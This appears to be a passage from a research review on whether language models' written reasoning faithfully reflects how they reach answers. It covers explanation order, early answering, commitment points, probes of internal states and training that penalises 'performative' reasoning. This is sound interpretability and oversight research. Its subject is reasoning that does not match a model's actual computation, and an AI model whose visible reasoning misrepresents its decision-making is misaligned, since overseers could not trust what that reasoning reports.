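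The explanations changed too. Those written before the choice mentioned distance more often than those written after it, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma. Drawing attention to distance may have changed the choices, but the experiment didn't test this. Because both the choices and the explanations changed, an explanation written first is a poor guide to why the same model chose as it did when it answered directly.

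### Should a faithful explanation leave the answer unchanged?

Liang and colleagues use agreement between the two orders to test faithfulness. They argue that if an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, moving it should have little effect on the answer, and that a large difference between the answers means the explanation is not causally grounded in the decision.

Switching the order can provide evidence about causal faithfulness, because an explanation written after the answer is not in the model's input when it produces that answer. If the explanation helps determine the answer, removing it from the input should change some answers. If it has no influence, moving it should change none, apart from changes caused by the request, chance or formatting.

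Agreement is also compatible with an explanation that matters. Suppose a model has to find the greatest common divisor of 4 and 6. It can answer 2 at once, and it also gets 2 by writing out Euclid's algorithm. The two orders agree, but if someone put an error into the written steps, the model might follow it to a wrong answer. Each outcome therefore has two possible explanations:

| | The answers agree | The answers differ |
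|---|---|---|
| The explanation affects the answer | It leads to the answer the model would have given anyway | It leads to a different answer |
| The explanation has no effect | The model answers from the question both times | The request, chance or formatting changed the answer |

Agreement across orders can be very misleading, as in LLaVA's results on Winoground. When the second image was correct, LLaVA's answers agreed across orders 98.7% of the time, but only 0.8% of them were right, because it almost always picked the first image. Its explanations would count as very faithful by Liang and colleagues' criterion, though they probably had nothing to do with the choice. Liang and colleagues describe these answers as stable but biased.

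The criterion doesn't work for explanatory faithfulness either, because a model that gives different answers in the two orders has performed two different computations, and each explanation could correctly describe the one it accompanied.

If an explanation written after the answer gives sufficient reasons for it, the same text placed before the answer should lead the model to the same answer. Researchers could test this by copying the explanation to the front, then comparing the result with what the model answers when given an explanation for another option. Simply switching the order doesn't test this, because the model writes a new explanation each time.

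### Faithfulness

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of the two orders in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM*. They tested 75 models (41 instruction-tuned and 34 base) on e-SNLI and two sets of common-sense questions. They reused the word-insertion test from their earlier work, with 20,000 insertions for each dataset.

Explaining before answering typically improved neither accuracy nor faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues suggest that the models didn't need to reason in advance on these tasks, so the explanation had little chance to affect the answer. The result therefore may not apply to problems like Yu and colleagues' formulas, where the written steps clearly help.

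This comparison needs a measure that accounts for how sensitive the answers are to inserted words, because order can change that sensitivity. Models that explained first were usually more confident in their answers, and fewer of the inserted words moderately affected those answers. The correlation between whether a word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it depends on how common influential words are. Suppose that explanations mention 80% of the words that change the answer and 30% of those that don't. The correlation is 0.50 if both kinds are equally common, but only 0.11 if there is one influential word for every hundred others, even though the explanations are equally informative.

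To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues introduced a score called F-AUROC. They asked instruction-tuned models for explanations of five different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. For each length they calculated two rates:

- True positive rate = the share of answer-changing words that the explanation mentions
- False positive rate = the share of other inserted words that it mentions

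The score is the area under the curve through these five points. It is 0.5 if mentioning a word is unrelated to whether the word mattered, and 1 if the explanations perfectly separate words that mattered from words that didn't. Explaining first didn't typically raise this score either, although larger models in each family scored higher.

One of their examples shows that an explanation can lead to an answer without mentioning what changed that answer. Qwen2.5-72B had to say which of two sentences violates common sense: "She purchased four supermarket tickets" or "She purchased four thether tickets". It wrote its explanation first, saying that "thether" isn't a word, and then rejected the second sentence. When the researchers added "irritably" before "purchased" in the first sentence, the model's explanation treated "thether" as a misspelling of "theater", and the model rejected the first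 sentence instead. Each answer follows from its explanation, but the second explanation never mentions "irritably", the only word added.

The text may have been causally necessary for the answer here, but it describes only the last part of the process. The inserted word changed how the model interpreted the misspelling before or while it wrote the explanation. Hong and Roth's results favoured reasoning written first, but their prompts differed in more than order.

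### Order during training

In the distillation studies described earlier, small models learned more from labels followed by reasoning than from the reverse order. Lin and colleagues found similar results for cars and robots:

| Training and use | Driving directions (F1) | Robot tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 73.5 | 62.0% |
| Think, then act | 72.1 | 67.1% |
| Decide, then explain | 74.5 | 69.2% |

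They attribute the advantage to what the model has to learn. With an image v, a prompt p, reasoning r and a decision d, the training losses for the decision are

Think-then-act: −ln P(d | v, p, r)

Decide-then-explain: −ln P(d | v, p)

During training, r is the reference reasoning, which may already include the right direction, so a model can reduce the first loss by copying it from the text. But to reduce the second loss, the model has to get the direction from the image and the prompt. The explanation still contributes to training through its own loss, which may be why deciding first also beat training without reasoning.

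The rows of the table differ in both training and use. The driving model trained on both orders helps separate the two. With the same weights, it scored 71.7 when it thought first and 74.0 when it decided first. That 2.3-point gap is almost as large as the 2.4-point gap between the models trained on one order each, so most of the advantage of deciding first may come from the order at the time of use.

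Training on both orders also seems to have made the model's decisions depend much less on its reasoning. Lin and colleagues replaced the reasoning with meaningless padding and measured how far the log probability of the correct decision fell. For the model trained only to think first, the average fall was 1.81, which corresponds to a probability about six times lower. For the model trained on both orders, which still wrote its reasoning first, the average fall was 0.31, which corresponds to a probability about 1.4 times lower.

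This suggests another way to read Liang and colleagues' fine-tuning results. They trained their models on the same explanations in both orders. On e-SNLI-VE contradictions, Qwen2.5-VL then scored 87.4 when it explained first and 88.4 when it answered first, and the two answers agreed 93.5% of the time, up from 58.1% before fine-tuning. They interpret the higher agreement as better alignment between explanations and predictions. But the model may have learned to recognise contradictions directly from the image, which would make the explanation less important. They didn't test this possibility by altering the explanations.

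Their training explanations could also have encouraged this. For e-SNLI-VE, Qwen2.5-VL wrote the explanations after seeing the correct label, and the researchers kept those that led to the correct label when placed before the answer. This favours explanations that leak the label, a problem Kumar and Talukdar warned about.

### Models that can fill in the explanation first

The language models discussed so far write from left to right. Masked diffusion models can fill in a reply in any order, so an answer at the top can depend on an explanation below it. LLaDA, the main diffusion model that Yu and colleagues tested, works as follows:

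1. The reply starts as a fixed number of blanks, here 256.
2. The network predicts a token for every blank at once. It has no causal mask, so each position can attend to positions on both sides.
3. The software keeps the prediction with the highest probability and turns the others back into blanks.
4. The network runs again with the new token in place, and the process repeats until no blanks remain.

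Suppose a user asks for an answer followed by reasoning. The network may at first assign high probability to parts of the reasoning but not to any one answer. The software then keeps those parts unchanged, and the network can use them as input when it predicts the answer again.

The table shows accuracy on the hidden-number problems. The relative drop is the difference between the two accuracies divided by the explanation-first accuracy.

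| Model and filling order | Explanation first | Answer first | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, always left to right | 91.8% | 29.4% | 68% |
| LLaDA, highest probability first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 17% |
| LLaDA, largest lead over the second choice first | 74.7% | 60.0% | 20% |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy first | 60.4% | 54.5% | 10% |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1% | 51.1% | 15% |
| LLaDA, forced left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 26% |

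Yu and colleagues state in their abstract that the largest drop for diffusion models is 14%, but the accuracies they report for LLaDA's standard method give a drop of 17%. LLaDA is much less sensitive to order than Qwen, but it is also much less accurate when both models reason before answering.

A third model, Dream, falls between Qwen and LLaDA. Answering first lowered Qwen's accuracy on the school maths problems of GSM8K by about 67 percentage points, Dream's by 46 and LLaDA's by 2. Dream is a diffusion model that its developers built from the weights of a left-to-right model, and Yu and colleagues suggest that it inherited some of that model's dependence on order. Dream and LLaDA differ in other ways, so this explanation remains untested.

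The researchers tested the mechanism by recording the step at which LLaDA finished filling in the answer. They compared its standard method with a control in which the same network had to fill the blanks from left to right.

| Formula | Forced left to right | Highest probability first |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | Step 10.0 | Step 10.1 |
| X + Y − Z | Step 10.1 | Step 12.8 |
| (X + Y) × Z | Step 11.9 | Step 63.1 |
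| (X − Y × Z) × W | Step 13.4 | Step 203.1 |

With the standard method, LLaDA filled in harder answers later. On the hardest formula, it had filled about 200 of the 256 positions before it completed the answer. Researchers can therefore tell whether an explanation could have influenced the answer from a record of the filling order, but not from the explanation's position in the finished text. To find out whether it did influence the answer, they would still have to change the explanation partway through.

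The delay explains only part of LLaDA's advantage. When forced to work from left to right, LLaDA completed the answer before any reasoning, yet its accuracy fell by 26%, compared with 68% for Qwen. Something else about the network or its training must help it answer directly. It might, for example, use the blank positions for extra computation. Random filling also produced a slightly smaller relative drop than the standard method, so choosing the most confident tokens first isn't essential for a small drop. Choosing them first did make answers more accurate in both orders.

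A long delay also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On the hardest formula, LLaDA got only 1 of 109 problems right, and it completed that answer much earlier than the wrong ones. On (X + Y) × Z, it completed correct answers around step 30 on average, well before the overall average of 63. Answers may come late mainly because the problem is too hard for the model.

The method can also fail by fixing the answer too soon. Because LLaDA predicts the whole reply at every step, Yu and colleagues could check when its drafts first listed the hidden numbers reliably. For X + Y − Z, this took 49 steps, but LLaDA had usually completed the answer by step 13. Accuracy levelled off at about 55% after step 20. They think finding the numbers and combining them were too similar in difficulty for the model's confidence to order them correctly.

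On X + Y + Z, LLaDA also completed its answer early, at around step 10, but still got about 99% right. Its drafts didn't reliably list the numbers until step 87, so it must have found and added them without writing them down first. On these problems, even a diffusion model's explanation came after the answer.

Longer replies made it harder for LLaDA to settle its reasoning before its answer. With 64 blanks, its drafts listed the numbers reliably within 4 to 11 steps for every formula, and its answers kept improving after that. With 256 blanks, listing the numbers reliably took 20 to 87 steps, and its answers improved less afterward. This is a drawback for harder problems, which often need more room for reasoning.

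## At what point in the reasoning does the answer stop changing?

A model that reasons before answering often settles on its answer well before the reasoning ends. The answer may never change on questions that mainly need recall, but it usually changes on hard maths problems, sometimes within a single sentence. Researchers measure this with a method called early answering, in which they cut the reasoning short and make the model answer from the part that is left.

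### Cutting the reasoning short

The test comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning, and a final prompt asks for the single most likely answer.
2. Software splits the reasoning into sentences and makes shortened versions: an empty one, the first sentence, the first two sentences, and so on.
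3. It puts each shortened version in place of the full reasoning, adds the same final prompt and records the forced answer.
4. The researchers count how often the forced answer at each cut matches the answer after the full reasoning.

Plotting the matches against the share of reasoning kept gives a curve that rises to 1 at the end. The score is the area over this curve (AOC), which is 1 minus the area under it. Suppose the matches are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning. With straight lines between these points, the average heights of the four quarters are 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00, so

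AOC = 1 − 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 1.00) = 0.15

An AOC of 0 means the model would have given the same answers without any reasoning. The score also depends on when the answers change. If the match rate had stayed at 0.6 until 75% of the way through the reasoning and then risen to 1.0, the reasoning would still have changed 40% of the answers, but the AOC would be 0.35. The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, because the test only compares the model's answers with each other.

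### Large differences between tasks

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they sampled 100 pieces of reasoning, which averaged four sentences in length.

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
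| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

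On the three science tasks, the reasoning changed fewer than 10% of the answers. On the algebra problems, it changed more than 60%, and answers forced before the last two sentences of the reasoning rarely matched the final one.

The area measures how much the answers depend on the reasoning, not how much the reasoning improves accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest area, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point. On HellaSwag, reasoning changed some answers and lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

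The second column of the table comes from a test in which another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. Multiplying the two gives the correct answer, 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The order of the tasks is almost the same as for early answering, but every area is larger. One likely reason is that a mistake points the model towards a different answer, while after a cut the model can still work from the question. The model also wrote a new continuation each time, so some answers may have changed by chance.

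Two further tests examined whether the reasoning could help the model through something other than its meaning. In one, a model that could not see the question paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. In the other, dots replaced the reasoning, up to the length of the longest reasoning sample. Accuracy did not rise on any task, so the extra tokens alone do not explain the benefit of reasoning.

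Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. To save computation, they measured only how often a model's answer changed when it was given all of its reasoning instead of none. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than it changed those of a 175-billion-parameter model. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning. A model therefore seems to depend most on its written reasoning when it is capable enough to use it but still needs it to answer well.

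Results on addition problems, where the researchers could set the difficulty, fit this account. Each problem had 2 to 16 numbers of two or three digits. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and each model did so more often on easier sums.

### Three ways to say when the answer settled

Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, so there is much more room for the answer to settle early. Later studies look for a single point in each piece of reasoning, but they define that point differently. Suppose a model is looking for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and researchers force an answer after each of five sentences:

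| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 3 | 21 | 7 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Probability of that answer | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The first correct answer comes after sentence 1. The last change comes at sentence 3, which this report calls the commitment point. The largest jump in confidence comes at sentence 4. Researchers who measure from the first correct answer count sentences 2 to 5 as surplus, even though the model switched to a wrong answer and back during them. A lucky guess also counts as a first correct answer, which matters on multiple-choice questions.

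The wording of the prompt that forces the answer could also affect where these points fall. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tested this for the point where the first correct answer appears. It varied the prompt and the random seed, and found that questions kept a similar order of difficulty.

### How much text follows the last change

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning from several open models. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages combine four very different tasks:

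| Task for Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed | Average number of changes | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 3.59 | 35.7% |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 7.15 | 42.6% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 64.7% |
| Choosing a software tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 41.3% |

The model almost always picked the same tool with or without reasoning, but its answer changed at least once on four out of five maths problems.

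Many changes were brief, such as from C to B and back to C a sentence or two later. Datta and colleagues also smoothed the results by counting a new answer only once it had lasted several sentences. Smoothing reduced the average number of changes on maths problems from 7.15 to 1.64. The published averages of 32% and 760 tokens fit the smoothed results better than the raw ones in the table.

The figure of 760 tokens seems to cover only queries in which the answer changed, since otherwise nearly all the reasoning about tools would count as coming after the last change. If so, it leaves out every query whose answer was fixed from the start, where all of the reasoning came after the answer was available. In the smoothed results, the answer changed in about 12 of the 1,000 tool queries, yet those 12 appear to account for a quarter of the average.

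*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger and more recent measurement, which forced an answer every 2,048 tokens in 3,551 pieces of reasoning from Qwen3.5-9B. On a set of hard problems, 54% of the thinking tokens came after the answer last changed, and 64% did on a broader set. In half of all cases, the answer stopped changing within the first 36% of the thinking.

Researchers can identify the last change only in hindsight, because a stable answer might still change later. Lorup tested a rule that stops the model once three forced answers in a row agree. The rule lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points, whereas stopping right after the last change would have left every final answer unchanged. Some of the text after an apparently stable answer therefore leads to corrections.

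### What the text reveals and what the model could already answer

A forced answer shows what the model would say at some point, but a person reading the reasoning may not be able to tell. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting the final answer from partial reasoning:

- a probe that reads the model's internal states across all the tokens so far
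- a forced answer from the model itself
- another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads only the text and can reply that the text does not yet indicate an answer

The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the probe or the forced answer is right much earlier than the text reader. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of them work, adds that the word does not imply deception.

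The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, where many questions need only recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were often correct from the start, while the text reader reached similar accuracy later. On the science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

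To measure this, they compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. The table shows the average difference between the text reader's rate and those of the other two methods. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the model became able to give it.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
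| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe gave one option more than 90% probability from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On another question, about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model began discussing the difference between the two versions, and its text and the probe both switched to a different option.

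Phrases that signal a change of mind seem to carry some information. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues found 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step in reasoning where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 0.045 in the rest. But these moments did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations tended to follow such shifts, while for GPT-OSS they tended to come before them.

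Model size had an effect similar to the one Lanham and colleagues found. For the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, a probe could predict the answer to a recall question early in the reasoning. For a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

### A jump within one sentence

The answer could settle gradually, as evidence builds up, or all at once. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the model's confidence in its forced answer after each sentence i:

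Δᵢ = confidence after sentence i − confidence after sentence i − 1

They call the sentence with the largest Δᵢ the commitment boundary. For GPT-OSS 20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On maths problems, confidence was mostly close to either its level without reasoning or its level after all the reasoning. So in most cases, one sentence took the model from no clear answer to its final one.

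Gemma 4 26B usually reached this sentence after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68%, depending on the task.

Scalena and colleagues studied only cases where reasoning clearly helped. They dropped every case in which the model answered correctly without reasoning, and they required the full reasoning to raise the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. They also removed cases where different answers began with the same token. This selection guaranteed a large rise in probability, but the rise could have been spread over many sentences, so its concentration in one is a real finding. However, the sample can't show how common such jumps are in all reasoning.

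Before the jump, the model sometimes held a different answer with high confidence. Reasoning with such intermediate guesses was 688 tokens long, compared with 306 for reasoning that went straight to the final answer. When GPT-OSS solved the same maths problem several times, it tended to go through the same wrong guesses, which suggests that they are regular stages in solving the problem.

The researchers also tested whether the text before the jump matters more than the text after it. On competition maths problems, they changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning by up to 5 and forced a new answer.

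| Share of numbers changed | Answer kept, numbers before the jump changed | Answer kept, numbers after the jump changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly had more influence, but the comparison was uneven. When the researchers changed numbers before the jump, they deleted everything after it, so the model had no intact text it could use to correct the changes. When they changed numbers after the jump, the whole derivation that led to the answer was still there. The later text also had some influence, because changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers. The next section discusses what a stable forced answer implies about that later text.

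### Does the task or the model matter more?

Boppana and colleagues conclude that how early a model commits to an answer depends on difficulty, with earlier commitment on easy recall questions than on hard science questions. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family has a stronger effect than difficulty.

Much of this disagreement could come from the choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues removed the questions each model could answer without reasoning, which are the easy ones for that model. They also used only maths, logic and graduate-level science, with no set of recall questions. This left little variation in difficulty, so differences between models would stand out more.

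Their measure also depends on how much a model writes after it reaches its answer. Suppose two models both reach their answer after 400 tokens. If one stops at 800 tokens and the other at 2,000, the first reached its answer at 50% of its reasoning and the second at 20%. A model can therefore have a lower percentage because it keeps checking for longer, even if it doesn't reach its answer any sooner. Training could easily produce this habit in one model family and not in another.

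Datta and colleagues didn't filter out the easy cases, and their results suggest that whether the answer changes depends more on the task than on the model. For Qwen3-4B, the share of queries whose answer never changed ranged from 19.4% to 97.7% across tasks. Across six models, it ranged from 50.3% to 67.9% on multiple-choice questions and from 8.0% to 31.2% on maths. Where the answer did change, though, neither the task nor the model clearly explains how much text came after it stopped changing.

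Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, also conclude that the task matters more than the model. They tested nine models on seven benchmarks, using a readout of the model's internal states instead of forced answers. At each step, they checked whether the readout had reached the correct answer and whether the text had stated it. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, and 58% of the detected mismatches came after the readout had stabilised. The researchers found no significant difference between their four main models, but that test compared averages over only seven benchmarks, which can hide large differences. On one set of exam questions, agreement was about 90% for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but only 19% for the 14-billion version. Difficulty can't easily explain that pattern, and part of it may come from the readout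 itself.

The model also appears to matter when the task stays the same. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gave 16 frontier models the same sentiment and school maths questions and measured how often individual steps were necessary for the answer. For most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. Some models trained to reason by reinforcement learning depended on their steps much more.

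Difficulty doesn't have a simple effect either, because a model can settle early on a question that is too hard for it. Early commitment is therefore a poor sign that a model knows the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Datta and colleagues measured only 5.2% accuracy, yet the answer never changed in 39.2% of cases. On problems from a 2026 maths competition, accuracy was 72.7% and the answer never changed in 27.2% of cases. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) covers only wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In 33.8% of them, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning.

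The task and the model's ability together probably determine whether reasoning changes the answer, while training probably has a large effect on how much the model writes after the answer stops changing.

### Training models to write less after the answer is settled

Training can discourage the extra text. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) trained a probe to recognise steps that come after the first correct forced answer. They then used it during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and receives a reward for correct attempts. If the probe's average score for an attempt was too high, the attempt received no reward, even if its answer was correct. The probe's input was the internal states of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processed the text, so training could not change how the probe worked.

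The table compares ordinary training with this filtered training. The first two columns of numbers show the share of reasoning texts that the probe flagged with a score of at least 0.9, or, for tool use, the average share of flagged steps.

| Task | Flagged, ordinary | Flagged, filtered | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
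| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Tool use | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Redux) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

Parekh and Goyal describe these as reductions of 11 to 100%, but the 100% reduction on school maths is a fall from 3 of 500 texts to none. The programming result is the most substantial, a fall from 35 of 131 texts to 10. GPT-4.1, a separate judge that did not see the probe's scores, also rated 73 of 100 programming texts as faithful after filtered training, up from 49. The drop in programming accuracy is only four problems, and at the best point during training, when the model answered with some randomness, the filtered version was ahead by 37% to 30%. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

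Simply penalising length produced the shortest reasoning on the programming task, but it raised the flagged share from 26.7% to 37.4%. The model had apparently cut useful steps and kept some of the repetition.

Lorup had more success with a different way of favouring short reasoning. The model attempted each training problem four times, and Lorup retrained it mainly on the two shortest correct attempts. After two rounds, Qwen3.5-9B used about a third fewer tokens on 8,983 new problems, and its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before. Of the thinking tokens cut, 86% were from after the commitment point. On the hard problems, the share of thinking after that point fell from 54% to 41%. The method's effect may depend on how wordy a model is to begin with, since it reduced Olmo-3-7B-Think's token use by only 1 to 4%.

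The shorter reasoning lowered accuracy on the longest problems. When Lorup let both versions of Qwen continue to 80,000 tokens, the retrained one solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems, and competition maths accounted for 15 of that difference.

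## Does a stable answer show that the rest of the reasoning did no work?

A stable forced answer shows that the model could already give that answer, but it doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning went unused. The model may have used the later text even though it had another way to reach the same answer, or it may have checked the answer and found no mistake. Forcing an answer also interrupts the model, which may then give an answer it hadn't settled on.

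Some researchers define their measures as if a stable answer showed that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on it. Parekh and Goyal call every step after the first correct forced answer "performative". They measure whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable, which they distinguish from whether the steps caused the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores reasoning 0 if the model gives the same answer without it and 1 if the answer changes. The paper notes that this tests whether the reasoning was necessary, not whether it had a causal influence.

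### Forcing an answer interrupts the model

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared two ways of getting an answer from the same partial reasoning. For a forced answer, they added a phrase that introduces the final answer and allowed at most 64 more tokens. For a free continuation, they let the model carry on reasoning. They sampled eight free continuations per problem and counted the problem as recoverable if at least six reached the correct answer. With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, after 10% of the reasoning, 70% of maths problems were recoverable, but the forced answer was correct for only 34%.

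On two of these problems, all eight free continuations were right and the forced answer was wrong. One asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The forced answer was 50, and it still lacked the minus sign 80% of the way through the reasoning. The other asked for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), where f(x) = 2ˣ. The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the intermediate value f(f(1)).

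Wang and Zhu describe the effect of the added phrase using total-variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d(free, forced) = max |P_free(E) − P_forced(E)|, over all events E

One such event is that the answer is correct, so the distance is at least as large as the difference for that event:

P_free(correct) − P_forced(correct) ≤ d(free, forced)

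Suppose free continuations from some partial reasoning are correct with probability 0.9 and forced answers with probability 0.3. The distance between the two answer distributions is then at least 0.6. This bound holds for any two ways of getting an answer, so it can't explain why these two differ. The phrase that forces an answer might keep the model from giving one it has already computed, or it might stop the model before it has computed one.

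The bound applies to one piece of partial reasoning at a time, so it doesn't cover the difference between 70% and 34%. The 70% is the share of problems that pass a threshold. If every problem had a true probability of 0.8 under both methods, all of them would belong above the threshold but forced accuracy would be 80%, a gap of 20 points even though the distributions are identical.

Forced accuracy also depends on the wording of the phrase used to force the answer. On 100 problems, of which 80% were recoverable, it ranged from 5% to 41% across five phrases. Every phrase fell far short of 80%, so Wang and Zhu reasonably conclude that the gap doesn't come from one particular format.

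In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) found that the wording of a request for an answer matters most early in the reasoning. When they asked in two different ways at the same point, the two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% in the final third. They also examined 134 cases in which a model had repeated a wrong forced answer. The model had settled on that answer in only 24.6% of these cases. In 56.7% it had not yet converged on the answer, and the rest were formatting errors.

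Forced answers still carry information about the reasoning. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped the model and took the most probable answer option at that point. When the reasoning was complete, this option matched the model's own answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases. When they replaced partial reasoning with reasoning about a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points in both models they tested. The objection is therefore strongest for cuts near the beginning of the reasoning, which are the cuts that make an answer look settled from the start.

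### Recoverable does not mean already computed

Wang and Zhu interpret their result as evidence that models know the answer before they can say it. But a free continuation also lets the model do the rest of the work. Several of their own results for Qwen3-32B suggest that this is often what happened:

- Starting again from nothing worked almost as well. On problems that the model could solve, a majority vote over eight fresh attempts was right 87.6% of the time, compared with 89.0% for continuations from the first 10% of the reasoning.
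- The continuations were no shorter than the reasoning they replaced. After a 10% cut, they averaged 2,276 tokens, while the original reasoning had 2,163 tokens left.
- Damaging the partial reasoning made little difference. When Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, the share of correct continuations fell only from 97.5% to 94.8%.
- On a smaller set of 50 problems, about 90% of continuations were correct after only 2% of the reasoning, or roughly 60 tokens. This share was about the same after 50%, while forced accuracy rose from 32% to 91%.

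Wang and Zhu conclude from the damage test that the model's answer is deeply embedded in its state. The result could also mean that the model solved the problem from the question and didn't need the partial reasoning.

In another comparison in the paper, eight fresh attempts scored 71.8% on the full set of maths problems, against 85.0% for their method. This seems to favour their view, but the model scored 82% with a single ordinary attempt, so something other than the missing partial reasoning probably lowered the score for the fresh attempts.

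Experiments with other models also show that an answer can be recoverable before any model has computed it. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gave one model's partial reasoning to other models, which could not see the first model's internal states. On competition maths, when these models could continue freely, 88% of their first correct answers came when the partial reasoning did not yet contain the correct answer. They must have worked it out from the partial reasoning, the question or both.

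Free continuations therefore overestimate how early a model has its answer, while forced answers can underestimate it. In Wang and Zhu's results, the accuracy of forced answers rose as the written reasoning got longer, as we would expect if the model was still computing the answer.

### The model may keep reasoning after an inserted stop

Some researchers try to end the reasoning by inserting the marker that normally closes a thinking block. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that a model may continue reasoning in its visible answer and then write the marker again. They call this spurious termination. The table shows how often this happened, averaged across five benchmarks, under two rules for when to stop.

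| Model | Stop when a trial answer is confident | Stop when trial answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

It never happened when the models ended their own reasoning. For R1-Distill-14B on maths problems, it became more common as the cut removed more text, reaching about 40% when the cut removed at least nine-tenths of the reasoning. The text before the second marker contained almost all the uses of "Wait", which these models often write when they reconsider something. That text also tended to be longer when the cut removed more reasoning (correlation 0.67).

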